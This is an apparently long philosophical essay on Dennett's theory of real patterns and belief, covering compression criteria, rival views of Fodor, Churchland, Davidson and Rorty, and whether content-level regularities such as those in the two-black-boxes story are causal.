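In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez defend the compression approach with a more general result about programming languages. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, however much data there is. That amount is trivial for a genome but may matter for 900 dots. At 25% noise, describing the dots as bars saves only about 170 bits, and an awkward language could need that many just to state the rule. Someone could also rig a language so that a one-letter command prints a particular random string. The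 usual remedy is to choose a small, general-purpose language, so whether a faint pattern in a little data is real depends partly on a convention. The problem is less serious for beliefs, because people produce so much behaviour.

Observers differ in which patterns they can notice. Human beings see the bars easily because their eyes and brains detect edges. If someone split the same 900 bits into groups of four and wrote each group as one of sixteen symbols, a moderately noisy frame would look random to them. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Other creatures might notice patterns that no human could, and Dennett says that these patterns would have been there all along.

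So the observer's abilities determine which patterns are useful to that observer, while the data and the coding language determine which ones save bits. Gładziejewski similarly separates the mathematical facts about compression from the question of which compression suits an agent's purposes. Dennett keeps a "loose but unbreakable link" to observers, because he thinks a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, but no particular observer has to recognise it or need it. The Martians' skill at physics therefore doesn't make human beliefs any less real.

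### Are there too many real patterns?

Most possible frames fail the test because there are too few short messages to describe them all. In any one code, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten bits. But when data do have a pattern, it is easy to find bad descriptions that also pass. A description of a perfect frame could include a hundred pointless bits and still be much shorter than the bit map.

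The philosophers of science James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude such padding in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. On their definition, a real pattern must be projectible, which means it supports calculations about cases nobody has yet observed. It must also carry information about some data more economically than the bit map does, and no simpler real pattern can be enough to calculate all of those data. They measured economy by "logical depth", the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program, so their definition takes the amount of calculation into account, as it should in the chess example.

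Suñé and Martínez replace logical depth with program length and find that padded patterns still count as real. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each into one string of 600 megabytes, and take two copies of it as the data. The first 200 megabytes are a real pattern, because they occur twice. Adding 200 megabytes of new random digits to them produces a 400-megabyte string that is just as informative about the data. Nothing under 600 megabytes can reproduce all of the data, so the padded string counts as real too. Suñé and Martínez solve this by discarding a pattern if a computer that already has a simpler one gains nothing from having it as well.

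The Martians' physical description of the stockbroker is far longer than the statement that he wants to buy 500 shares, so it can't make that statement superfluous in this sense. Only a simpler description that predicted as much could do that, such as one from a theory of the brain. The same rule excludes beliefs that don't help with prediction. The woman's belief that it is raining helps to predict that she will take her umbrella, but adding that she believes it is raining in a leap year makes the description longer without predicting anything more.

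Suñé and Martínez admit that someone can make any string count as real by inventing data that contain it twice, so they say the data must come from actual research. They leave open exactly what this requires.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, raises the more radical objection that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever remains when you subtract it. Scientists make use of this, treating as a pattern for one purpose what they treat as noise for another. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find a smooth bulge that puts the surface about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and attribute it to the earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka, and attribute these to uneven gravity. A difference of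 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal belongs to a finer pattern due to tides, winds, currents and other causes.

McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He argues that prediction can't separate real patterns from bogus ones, because every pattern is present in new data at some level of noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He argues that compression can't separate them either. Suppose a cause produces a pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. If the other causes at work were different, the noise would be different too, and a bogus pattern might give a shorter description even though the original cause was still operating.

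Dennett could accept the point about causes, since he resists saying that the bars are in the noisiest of his six frames even though the same program printed them all. He asks whether a pattern is in the data, while McAllister asks whether it is evidence of a structure that produced the data. One limit on noise also isn't arbitrary, because when the bars are wrong about half the dots, they save no bits and a gambler who bets on them wins nothing. A great many patterns will do better than that, so McAllister is right that the test doesn't single out one pattern as the real one.

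His positive argument is weaker. He reasons that because the world produces all of the data, some part of the world must produce each component. But a shop that takes in $10 can write this as $17 minus $7 even if nobody paid $17.

If McAllister were right, beliefs would be real, but so would the patterns that astrologers describe, and calling a pattern "real" would no longer help Dennett's argument. Dennett said that nobody has become rich by betting on astrology's patterns, only by selling them. Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett intended to reply to each chapter of the 2026 book containing McAllister's essay, but died before he could.

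### Charging for the interpretation

Millhouse thinks that compression isn't enough to make a pattern real, because it doesn't account for how much interpretation the observer does before any pattern appears. The Santa Fe Institute, in its summary of his paper *Really Real Patterns* (2021), gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They meant it as a warning that turning scanner readings into a map of brain activity takes a good deal of interpretation, which can introduce patterns that aren't there.

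Millhouse's replacement is based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. The interpretation can be written as a program that takes a physical state of the system as input and outputs the corresponding state of the model. If a short program can do this faithfully, the system really has the pattern. The more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is. The program can be short when the physical states that correspond to the same model state resemble one another and differ from those that correspond to other model states.

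The calculator does well by this standard. A program can count every voltage above a certain level as high and every other voltage as low, and it needs only a few more lines to turn rows of highs and lows into numbers. The lectern does badly, because no short rule would connect the states of its molecules to the positions in a chess game. Somebody could pair each successive state with a position in a famous game and claim that the lectern was playing chess, but the program would have to list the pairs, and so would already contain the game.

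*Really Real Patterns* also fills the gap in Dennett's chess example, since the chess pattern now counts as less real if an observer needs a more complex rule to match gliders to moves. In a companion paper, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse questions Dennett's assumption that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of the system's detailed behaviour, and argues that data scientists' practice doesn't support it. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) uses a similar measure, treating the complexity of the map from a detailed theory to a coarser one as a sign of how surprising the coarse behaviour will seem. A pattern that needs a very complex map would therefore be surprising on this account and barely real on Millhouse's.

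Beliefs are a harder case than voltages. The many movements that would have counted as the stockbroker's order have little in common physically. A program that recognised them all as the same order would have to contain a lot of information about English, telephones and the stock market. If Putnam and Burge are right about Oscar and his duplicate, it would also need information about a thinker's surroundings. So beliefs are probably less real by Millhouse's standard than the numbers in a calculator. They are still much more real than the lectern's chess game, because one program could interpret millions of people in new situations, while the lectern's list covers only what is already on it.

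A simple interpretation doesn't settle what a state means either. On Block's reading of the calculator, "12" means twenty-four. The program for this reading has to double the result, which makes it only slightly longer than the program for the usual reading. Millhouse's test can exclude absurd readings, but it barely favours twelve over twenty-four.

### Beliefs and the other sciences

Ladyman and Ross repaired Dennett's definition of real patterns, which he had used to defend beliefs, and extended it to the objects of every science. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, summarizes the view as "to be is to be a real pattern". Boyle's law, for instance, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a fixed temperature, whatever molecules the gas consists of. It holds only approximately, and not at all for a few particles in a huge container. On this view gases, chemical bonds and species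 are patterns, and beliefs would be real in the same way.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses the example of a sealed box of fluid. A complete description of its roughly 10^24 atoms requires six numbers for each atom, three for position and three for velocity, whereas a description of the fluid requires only certain constants and how density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. The atoms are separate points in mostly empty space while the fluid is continuous, so the fluid isn't just the atoms added together. Wallace calls the fluid a pattern in what the atoms do, and considers the pattern real because the theory of fluids explains and predicts so much.

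He holds that electrons are also patterns, in underlying fields. He therefore thinks that anyone who denies that beliefs exist on the grounds that they are only patterns should also deny that fluids and electrons exist. People have beliefs at the scale and in the circumstances where treating them as rational works. This limit doesn't make beliefs less real, because similar limits apply to fluids.

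Wallace also sees a difficulty, which is that calling a pattern real changes nothing about how a scientist uses it. His solution is that the facts are about how one theory arises from another, and that talk of what exists is a helpful way to put the results into ordinary language. The comparison of minds with fluids is weaker here than it looks. Physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the physics of atoms, and they have calculated the right values for some gases. Wallace says scientists have at most fragments of such a derivation for minds. The success of the intentional stance is evidence that a derivation is possible, but nobody has produced one.

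Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is also misleading because it has a bottom level, the cells, and the only way to find a glider is to look at those cells. Scientists usually require several independent kinds of evidence. Physicists accepted atoms once very different methods gave the same figure for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Geologists accepted moving continental plates after magnetic measurements of the ocean floor agreed with older evidence from rocks and fossils.

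For beliefs this is a stricter requirement than compression, and often a reasonable one. If the woman believes that it is raining, she should not only take her umbrella but also say yes when someone asks whether it's wet out, bring in the washing, and turn down a bet that the street is dry. An observer who had to attribute a different belief to explain each action would have only a list of her actions, not a pattern. Dennett could count the dots in a frame, but he never said what the bit map of a person would be, so nobody can calculate how many bits a belief saves. An observer doesn't need that number to check whether different kinds of evidence agree.

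## Beliefs as abstract objects and not items in the head

If the woman's belief that it is raining is a pattern in what she says and does, a surgeon who opened her skull would not find it there as a separate part. Dennett does not think this is a reason to doubt that she has the belief. A car has a centre of gravity, even though a mechanic who took the car apart would not find it among the pieces.

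### Centres of gravity and lost socks

An object's centre of gravity is its balance point. Where gravity is uniform, the position of this point along any line is the average position of the object's parts, weighted by their masses:

x̄ = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no metal, but it is still useful. A lorry parked on a slope will topple if the vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its wheels, and someone who knows this needn't work out the pull of gravity on every bolt.

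Dennett calls both beliefs and centres of gravity abstract objects, or "abstracta", a term he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach contrasted abstracta with "illata". *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) explains that illata are items that a theory posits and that interact causally with one another. A virus would be one. Klempner also explains that people feel torn about whether objects really have centres of gravity because the bit of matter at that point need not differ from any other bit, yet objects move as if gravity acted on them at a single point. Someone who understands both facts has nothing left to find out about whether centres of gravity are real.

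Philosophers have objected to Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity on opposite grounds. In a 1988 review, Peter Smith said that describing the attraction between the earth and the moon as one between two point masses is a good first approximation but strictly false. If beliefs are like that, talk of beliefs only approximates some truth that could be put more accurately without them. Smith pointed out that Dennett claims more than this, because he says that the intentional stance reveals a pattern people would otherwise miss. In the same year, Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are real. The earth pulls on every part of the moon, but the sum of those pulls acts through a point.

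Smith and Dretske agree about the physics. The moon's centre of gravity is at a single point, even though the moon's mass is not all there. So comparing beliefs to centres of gravity doesn't imply that beliefs are useful falsehoods.

Dennett replied by separating two questions. The first is whether abstract objects exist, and any answer applies equally to useful and useless ones. He illustrated this with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as precise as a centre of gravity and has the same metaphysical standing, but it is useless for prediction. The second question is which abstract objects are worth learning about and using. Centres of gravity are, because they help physicists describe real forces.

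Dennett also considered the centre of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south and as many to the east as to the west. He doubted that any scientific theory needed this point, which shifts as people travel. But he was sure that it had moved west over the previous ten years, and because that movement reflects a real trend, the point is more useful than the sock centre. Such points can be more or less useful, just as patterns can shorten a description by a lot or a little.

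The comparison is weak in one respect, because two people who apply the formula correctly to the same lorry will get the same answer, but nobody has a formula for calculating beliefs from the state of a brain and its surroundings. Dennett's account of belief can even look circular, since he says that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as would be rational given one's other beliefs and desires. He compares this to valence in chemistry, which concerns how an element's atoms combine with those of other elements. An account of one element's valence has to mention the valences of others, but chemists can test the predictions of the whole system. Attributions of belief can be tested in the same way if, taken together, they lead to predictions that could fail.

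### A program that gets its queen out early

Dennett's best-known case of a belief without a matching item dates from the 1970s. The designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program thinks "it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because anyone playing that program could expect to chase its queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but it contained no rule to that effect.

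Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen usually attacks more squares than any other piece, so bringing her out raises the score, and the program will tend to do it early, though its code need not mention openings. Dennett said that such a trait emerges innocently from the program's workings, and Robinson (1996), in *Evolution and Self Evidence*, agrees that mild realism involves emergence only in an acceptable sense.

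The example was aimed at Fodor's view that each belief is a sentence in the brain's own language. Klempner says that on this view, someone with a suitable scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point to part of a man's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white."

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor accepted Dennett's description of the chess program but denied that it was a counterexample. A machine doesn't have to represent its rules, because engineers can build them into the way it works. Some rules must be built in, since a machine that had to look up a rule before every step would also need a rule for looking up rules. But the machine does have to represent whatever the rules operate on, which in chess means the current position and the positions that might follow. Fodor's theory requires explicit representation only for thoughts that cause behaviour. The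 thought that it had better get the queen out early is never a step in the program's reasoning and causes none of its moves, so the theory doesn't require the program to represent it.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a chess player could do without representations. The program has to keep track of its queen's position because that position changes from move to move and affects the program's choices. The woman's brain must likewise register today's rain somehow, or she would take her umbrella every day or never.

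But Dennett doesn't have to deny this. An attribution of belief can be informative and predictive even if nothing in the system matches it, as Fodor grants in his reply. Fodor must then make an awkward choice. Either the program doesn't really think that it should get its queen out early, or it does and this has nothing to do with its early queen moves. People also attribute such beliefs to human players, to explain how they play. Many ordinary beliefs seem to have no matching item in the head. The woman believes that umbrellas keep off rain, that they work on Tuesdays, and that they work in Belgium, but it seems very unlikely that she has a sentence in her head for each.

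Even explicitly stored data need not include a separate item for each belief. A chess program can store a position as twelve strings of 64 bits, one string for each kind of piece of each colour, with a 1 for every square that such a piece occupies. The program can work out from these strings that a knight is protecting a bishop, but no stored item has just that content.

Fodor had other reasons for thinking that the brain uses a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out one of them. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas a tourist who had memorised a phrase book might be able to say only one. The same seems true of thinking these things, and a natural explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be recombined. This is a good argument that whatever does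 the thinking has structure. The chess program also has such structure, since if it can represent a white queen attacking a black rook, it can represent a black rook attacking a white queen, but it has no item that corresponds to its preference for moving its queen early.

### How order can arise without a blueprint

It may seem odd that behaviour is orderly enough for the intentional stance to work if nothing in the head corresponds one to one to a belief. Dennett responded with another example that uses printed dots.

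Fodor thinks that beliefs are like the perfect bars in the original frames, to which a program added noise. On his view, the head contains exact states that are partly hidden by the believer's slips and observers' mistakes. If he is right, an instrument that could read the brain's sentences by their form (Dennett calls it a "syntactoscope") would show the pattern more clearly than behaviour does.

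Dennett made the new frames almost the other way round:

1. He scattered black dots around five vertical lines, most thickly close to the lines. This gave blurry stripes with no edges.
2. He had the program pick a spot at random and look at three dots, one above the other. If at least two were black, all three became black. Otherwise all three became white.
3. He repeated this many times.

If each dot in a column has a chance *p* of being black, independently of the others, the vote comes out black with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is about 78% for a column that is 70% black, and about 22% for one that is 30% black. Dark columns therefore get darker and light ones lighter, until the stripes look like bars with sharp edges, even though no step in the process draws a bar.

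Someone who looked closely could tell the two sets apart, because the original program nearly always puts its edges at exactly 10, 20, 30 and so on, while the voting process sometimes puts one at 9 or 11. Dennett argues that it can be sensible to describe both sets as bars even when one knows how each was produced.

Dennett thinks evolution and learning do much to make a creature's behaviour follow rules of good reasoning, even though the creature may not represent those rules anywhere, just as the shape of a bird's wing fits aerodynamic principles. He cites Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in 1957 that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would generally be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. She found the account interesting because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

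Language may be what makes beliefs seem precise. When someone asks the woman whether it's raining, she has to choose a word, even if all she has is an impression of grey sky, a faint noise on the window and an inclination to hurry. Her "yes" makes her state of mind sound more definite than it is.

The second set of frames proves only that such a process is possible, not that brains work this way. Dennett doesn't claim to have refuted Fodor, only to have shown that Fodor's realism goes well beyond the evidence. The two accounts differ over mistakes. If there are exact sentences in the head, there is always a fact about which belief a slip departed from, but there may be no such fact if the order is a product of many small processes.

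### Five views of the pattern

Dennett placed his own view among those of four other philosophers. All of them accept that people predict one another well, or at least seem to, by talking about beliefs and desires, but they disagree about what the pattern is.

For Fodor, a belief is a pattern of structures in the brain. He also thinks a mental symbol gets its content mainly from its causal ties to things in the world, not from its role among other symbols. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, notes that Fodor was prepared to accept the startling consequence that a creature's entire mental life could be the thought that three is a prime number. If beliefs are patterns in what a whole system does, this is impossible, because that thought would have no pattern to belong to.

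Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, uses a frog to illustrate the same difference. Suppose that everything about how the frog lives, including the consequences of its various possible mistakes, favours saying that it takes the thing in front of it to be a fly. A realist like Fodor must allow that the frog might really believe something else, such as that there is a little black thing there. Dennett denies that this is possible, because he thinks the frog's belief consists in nothing beyond these facts about how it lives.

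Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that the pattern is in observable behaviour, where an interpreter can find it. He also accepted that two different interpretations of a person may fit equally well, but he thought this was no more troubling than being able to give the same real temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett thinks that interpretations, unlike temperature scales, can lead to conflicting predictions. Two observers of a woman called Ella might idealise her behaviour differently, treat different actions as noise, and so sometimes disagree about what she will do, even about whether she will take her own life. Each might be right in some of these cases and wrong in others, with neither doing better in the long run. Dennett's realism is milder than Davidson's because he thinks that both observers could have found real patterns, with no deeper fact about which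 one gives Ella's true beliefs.

Richard Rorty thought the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. On this view, belief talk might appear to succeed because people agree that it does. Dennett replies that sailors do better off the coast of Maine with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. He thinks the success of belief talk needs the same kind of explanation.

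Paul Churchland accepted that belief talk predicts well but denied that beliefs exist. He compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid in the speaker's brain. He expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would give up on beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett grants that a description of the brain would account for more of the noise, but it might take so much work to use that hardly anyone would want it. Similarly, Jones could do well by betting on the simple bars without doing Brown's calculations.

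The convenience of talking about beliefs doesn't prove that they exist. Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted where the planets would appear, though they don't travel on the circles he gave them. The regularities he described were real, but he was wrong about what produced them. Dennett and Churchland largely agree about what underlies talk of beliefs but draw opposite conclusions about whether beliefs exist. Which of them is right depends on whether "belief" names a pattern in behavior or a mechanism that is supposed to produce it.

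### Does ordinary psychology assume inner causes?

Klempner distinguishes two kinds of question with an example that Dennett borrowed from Fodor. Asked why Wheaties, a brand of cereal, is the breakfast of champions, a dietician might say that it contains vitamins, while a philosopher might say that a fair number of champions eat it for breakfast. The dietician explains what the cereal does for champions, and the philosopher explains what it means to call it their breakfast. Fodor mostly asks the first kind of question, about what goes on in a believer's head, and Dennett mostly asks the second, about what it means to call someone a believer. Both questions could have good answers, unless calling someone a believer already implies something about what is in the head.

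Fodor thought that it does. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote the three conditions that he laid down for a psychology to count as endorsing beliefs and desires:

- The states it posits are semantically evaluable, as a belief is when it is true or false.
- They have causal powers.
- The generalisations implicit in everyday talk of beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

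Fodor said he was stipulating this because it seemed plausible to him, and that "squabbling about intuitions strikes me as vulgar". Dennett can accept the first and third conditions, but the second is difficult because Fodor took it to require states in the head that cause behaviour.

Fodor also wanted a respectable science to recognise such states. Jones and colleagues ask why this should matter, since no science recognises comfortable chairs, Picasso prints or legally binding sales, and nobody concludes that there aren't any. They suggest that beliefs are different because people cite them in causal explanations. If science found no such causes, those explanations would be false, and it would hardly matter whether anyone kept using the word "belief". But this assumes that explaining an action by a belief means citing an inner cause. Fodor's other argument was that people can't do without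 talk of beliefs. Dennett complained in his review that this doesn't show that beliefs are inner states, and Fodor's opponents had never denied that such talk was indispensable.

In *What Was I Thinking?*, De Brigard (2007) notes that Fodor and eliminativists such as Churchland both assume that the truth of statements about beliefs has consequences for what mental states are like, and he rejects this assumption. Fodor needs it to conclude that there are inner states of the right kind, and the eliminativists need it to conclude that there are no beliefs.

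Robinson (1995), in *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology*, found no sufficient reason to believe that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes, or that beliefs are in fact internal states that cause actions. He examined explicit arguments for the first claim, including one by the developmental psychologist Henry Wellman, and judged them unsuccessful.

In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing later experiments. He distinguishes two kinds of cause. One produces its effect through a mechanism, as a stone does when it breaks a window. The other is anything without which the effect would not have happened. All sides can agree that the woman's belief is a cause of her action in the second sense. They disagree about whether people also think of the belief as part of the mechanism that moved her arm. Gilbert Ryle had argued in 1949 that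 they don't. On his view, to say that she believes it is raining is to say that she is inclined to act, think and feel as if it were. In the same way, the brittleness of glass helps explain why a window breaks when a stone hits it, but brittleness is not another object striking the window.

Psychologists have a standard test of whether children understand belief. A child watches the owner of an object put it away and leave the room, sees another person move it, and has to say where the owner will look for it. From about the age of four, most children say that the owner will look in the old place. They understand that people act on how they take things to be, but this doesn't show that they picture the belief as a part inside the owner. Children who pass such tests also tend to be better at working out what would have happened if things had been different, but that is reasoning about how one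 thing depends on another.

Research on how people explain behaviour fits Ryle's view a little better. Preschool children explain physically caused movements, such as being knocked over, almost entirely in physical terms, and explain nearly all intended actions by what the person thought or wanted. Children learn to pass the tests sooner if their parents talk with them about how actions depend on beliefs, while talk about physical causes has no such effect. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, an outcome depended on the deliberate actions of two people, only one of whom was physically connected to it. Participants rated both people as causes to about the same degree.

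Lombrozo's result is less relevant than it looks, because it concerns the link between a person and an outcome in the world. Someone could think that this link needn't be physical and still think that a belief physically moves the person's arm. None of the studies of belief attribution that Curry reviews was designed to test whether people think beliefs physically move the body. He says he has shown only that nobody has supported the assumption that people treat beliefs as inner causes, not that it is false. He finds that psychologists who make this claim tend to support it with a 1963 argument of Davidson's about acting for a reason, not with data.

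Curry separates what people say about belief from what they do when they attribute one. This allows for the objection that many people, if asked, would say that beliefs cause actions by some process in the head. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014), who also rejects the view that everyday psychology is a theory about causally effective inner states, similarly distinguishes a body of knowledge from a skill. A pitcher can throw a curveball without being able to say much about how it works, and what he does say may be wrong.

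Ordinary talk does seem to involve some inner causes, though. If the woman remembers the forecast halfway to the gate and turns back, it is natural to say that remembering made her turn back. Remembering is an event at a particular moment, and Fodor's reply to the chess example is strongest for events of this kind. Her belief that umbrellas keep off rain, which she has had for years, isn't an event. People may well be committed to an inner cause when they talk about her remembering but not when they talk about this belief.

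So Churchland can't infer the absence of beliefs from the absence of sentences in the brain without a better argument about what "belief" means, and Fodor can't use the meaning of the word to show that beliefs as Dennett describes them are too thin to count. Neither point shows that a pattern in behaviour can cause any of that behaviour. Robinson finds mild realism attractive but was not satisfied with Dennett's very brief account of how beliefs cause things.

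## The argument that a content-level regularity is a causal one

In a single footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett explained how beliefs cause things. Readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers, like a car's shadow, which moves in a regular way but affects nothing. Dennett replied that their idea of causation was too simple. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right kind has "ipso facto discovered a causal power". He meant a difference in the world that makes a further difference, which scientists can test for by changing one thing and watching another.

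### A sign in a restaurant window

Dennett's example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". It will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York will come to believe they can eat there for free. Changing the sign's colour or lettering will matter less than changing the meaning passers-by can perceive.

An experimenter could add a Japanese translation and try both signs in both cities, presumably with these results:

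| | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| English sign | crowd | few people |
| Japanese sign | few people | crowd |

The best predictor of the crowd is whether the people walking past can read the sign as an offer of free food. Neither the shapes on the sign nor the city predicts the crowd by itself. A tiny physical change, such as turning "Lunch" into "Lurch", would keep the crowd from forming, while a good translation that replaced every mark would still draw a crowd in a city where people read that language.

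The English sign still means "free lunch" in Tokyo, where it attracts hardly anyone. So the example is better evidence that beliefs have causal power than that words do. Dennett thought philosophers resist such examples because they have "pinched notions of causality", taken from a few cases in physics and chemistry where strict laws cover every instance.

A critic could reply that the two signs merely set off similar chains of nerve signals in people who went to different schools. Nobody can trace those chains in a crowd, so it is hard to say what the critic's account leaves out. Dennett's next example was a machine in which scientists can trace every step.

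### Two boxes and a wire

Dennett's *Two Black Boxes* (1992) tells a story he first made up in response to a talk by Jaegwon Kim, who formulated the exclusion argument. A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. The red light flashes whenever someone presses *a*, and the green light whenever someone presses *b*. Scientists try this a few billion times under all sorts of conditions. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so they conclude that something in the wire carries it.

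They expect to find something simple, such as a low voltage for one button and a high voltage for the other. Instead, each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different order every time.

Box B contains an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and a huge database. The scientists can follow any string of bits through it. The processor performs a few billion operations and ends with a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green one. A given string always produces the same result, although the intermediate steps vary each time because the computer keeps a copy of everything it receives.

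The scientists then disconnect box A and send box B strings of their own. An exact copy of a "red" string turns on the red light again, but changing even one bit nearly always turns on the amber light. Nearly all random strings turn on the amber light too. Nobody can tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B or working through the program by hand.

Box A holds a different make of computer running a different program. The program checks a fast internal clock before composing each string. The clock explains why the strings never repeat, but not why the strings from button *a* turn on the red light. The scientists also discover that about once in a billion presses, a button produces a string that turns on the wrong light.

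Finally the builders, Al and Bo, explain the boxes. Each had spent years on an expert system, a program that stores facts and derives further facts from them. When someone presses *a*, box A selects a statement recorded as true, translates it into English and sends it in ASCII, a code that represents letters as bits. Box B translates the sentence into its own format, a Swedish version of the programming language Lisp, and checks it against its own database. If the sentence is true according to that database, the red light flashes. Pressing *b* sends a false sentence, which turns on the green light. The amber light comes on when box B receives anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence.

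After that, anyone can make red strings. "Whales don't fly" will do, and "New York is the capital of Spain" makes a green one.

In *Get Real*, Dennett called this an improvement on his story about the Martian predictors. The Martians could fail to notice that many different movements all count as ordering shares. But anyone who can predict each flash of the lights will also notice that *a* goes with red, and will want to know why.

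Dennett tells a story instead of listing premises, but his argument amounts to this:

1. If changing one thing reliably changes another, the link between them is causal.
2. Changing what a string says reliably changes which light comes on.
3. What the red strings have in common is that each says something box B counts as true.
4. No description of the strings' form alone would explain the link between buttons and lights.

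Dennett concludes that content belongs in the explanation of a causal regularity, and that the same holds for people, whose brains are also syntactic engines.

### Predicting storms from a barometer

The footnote is wrong if it means that every predictive pattern is a causal power. A low barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and that storms follow on 15 of those days and on only 4 of the other 80. Someone who sees a low reading on an accurate barometer should put the chance of a storm at 75%. But someone who forces the needle to "low" every day will still get 19 storms in 100 days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains a notation for this difference that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

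P(storm | reading low) = 0.75

P(storm | do(reading low)) = P(storm) = 0.19

The "do" means that someone has set the reading and not just observed it.

The correlation between barometer readings and storms passes Dennett's test for a real pattern, because someone could use it to shorten a record of the weather or to win bets. But a falling barometer doesn't cause a storm. A pattern can therefore be real without being causal, so showing that beliefs are real patterns doesn't yet show that they cause anything.

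The equations of physics also don't always indicate what causes what. *Causal Stance* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) points out that Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without marking any of them as the cause. People normally change an object's acceleration by changing the force on it, which the paper writes as a := f/m, where := means that the right side sets the left. Similarly, warming a room changes the thermometer's reading, but changing the reading doesn't warm the room. The intentional stance, as a method of prediction, has the same limitation as the equations. An observer can predict from the woman's belief about the rain that she will take her umbrella, but can also infer what she believes from seeing her take it.

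Dennett's footnote mentions manipulation as well as prediction, though, and the barometer fails that part of his test. The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what a fair manipulation requires. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter needs a way of changing X that meets four conditions:

- It completely determines X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless pill breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect to.
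- It doesn't share a cause with Y that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

These conditions already mention causes, so they can't define causation in other terms. Dennett doesn't need a definition, only a way to check.

The buttons pass the test, because *a* will still turn on the red light if the scientists toss a coin to decide which button to press. Some philosophers in the story deny that this regularity is causal, and others reply that pressing the button turns on the light just as surely as turning the ignition key starts a car. The reply is correct, but it only concerns buttons and lights. When Dennett retold the story in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he gave the doubters a better reason, which is that truth is an abstract property and so can't cause anything. He kept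 the same reply, but it doesn't answer that objection, because pressing the button could cause the light to turn on even if the truth of the sentences had no part in it.

Whether an abstract property can be a cause depends partly on the first premise. Some philosophers hold that a cause must transfer energy or something similar to its effect, and the truth of a sentence doesn't do that. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a theory implies that a gardener who fails to water a plant doesn't cause its death. On Woodward's approach, the gardener does cause the death, because watering the plant would have saved it. Dennett's argument depends on something like Woodward's view, which many scientists and statisticians find natural.

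The second premise is that changing the content changes the light, and the scientists can test this too. If they send "Eight is less than nine", the red light comes on, but if they reorder the words to send "Nine is less than eight", the green one does. If they replace "Whales don't fly" with "No whale can fly", nearly all the bits change but the content stays the same, and the light stays red.

Woodward's second condition still poses a difficulty. The scientists can't change what a string means without changing some of its bits, and the processor responds to bits. A critic could compare the content to the useless pill and the bits to the patients' hopes. But a doctor can separate the pill from the hopes by giving it in secret, whereas nobody can deliver a sentence without bits. Similarly, nobody can raise the temperature of a gas without making its molecules move faster, and people don't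 usually take this as a reason to deny that temperature has effects. The comparison with temperature is imperfect, because a gas's temperature depends only on the gas, while the meaning of a string of bits depends on things outside it.

The theory of causal abstraction offers more exact versions of such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to say what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation. Roughly, a simple causal model is faithful to a complicated mechanism if changes to the mechanism have the results that the model predicts. A simple model of box B would have one variable with three values: true, false and not a sentence. Swapping a string for another with the same value should leave the light as it was, and swapping it for one with a different value should change the light in the predicted way. Box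 B passes this test, but it would also pass if the three values were called 1, 2 and 3. The test therefore confirms that the strings fall into these groups without establishing that meaning defines the groups.

### True, or true according to box B

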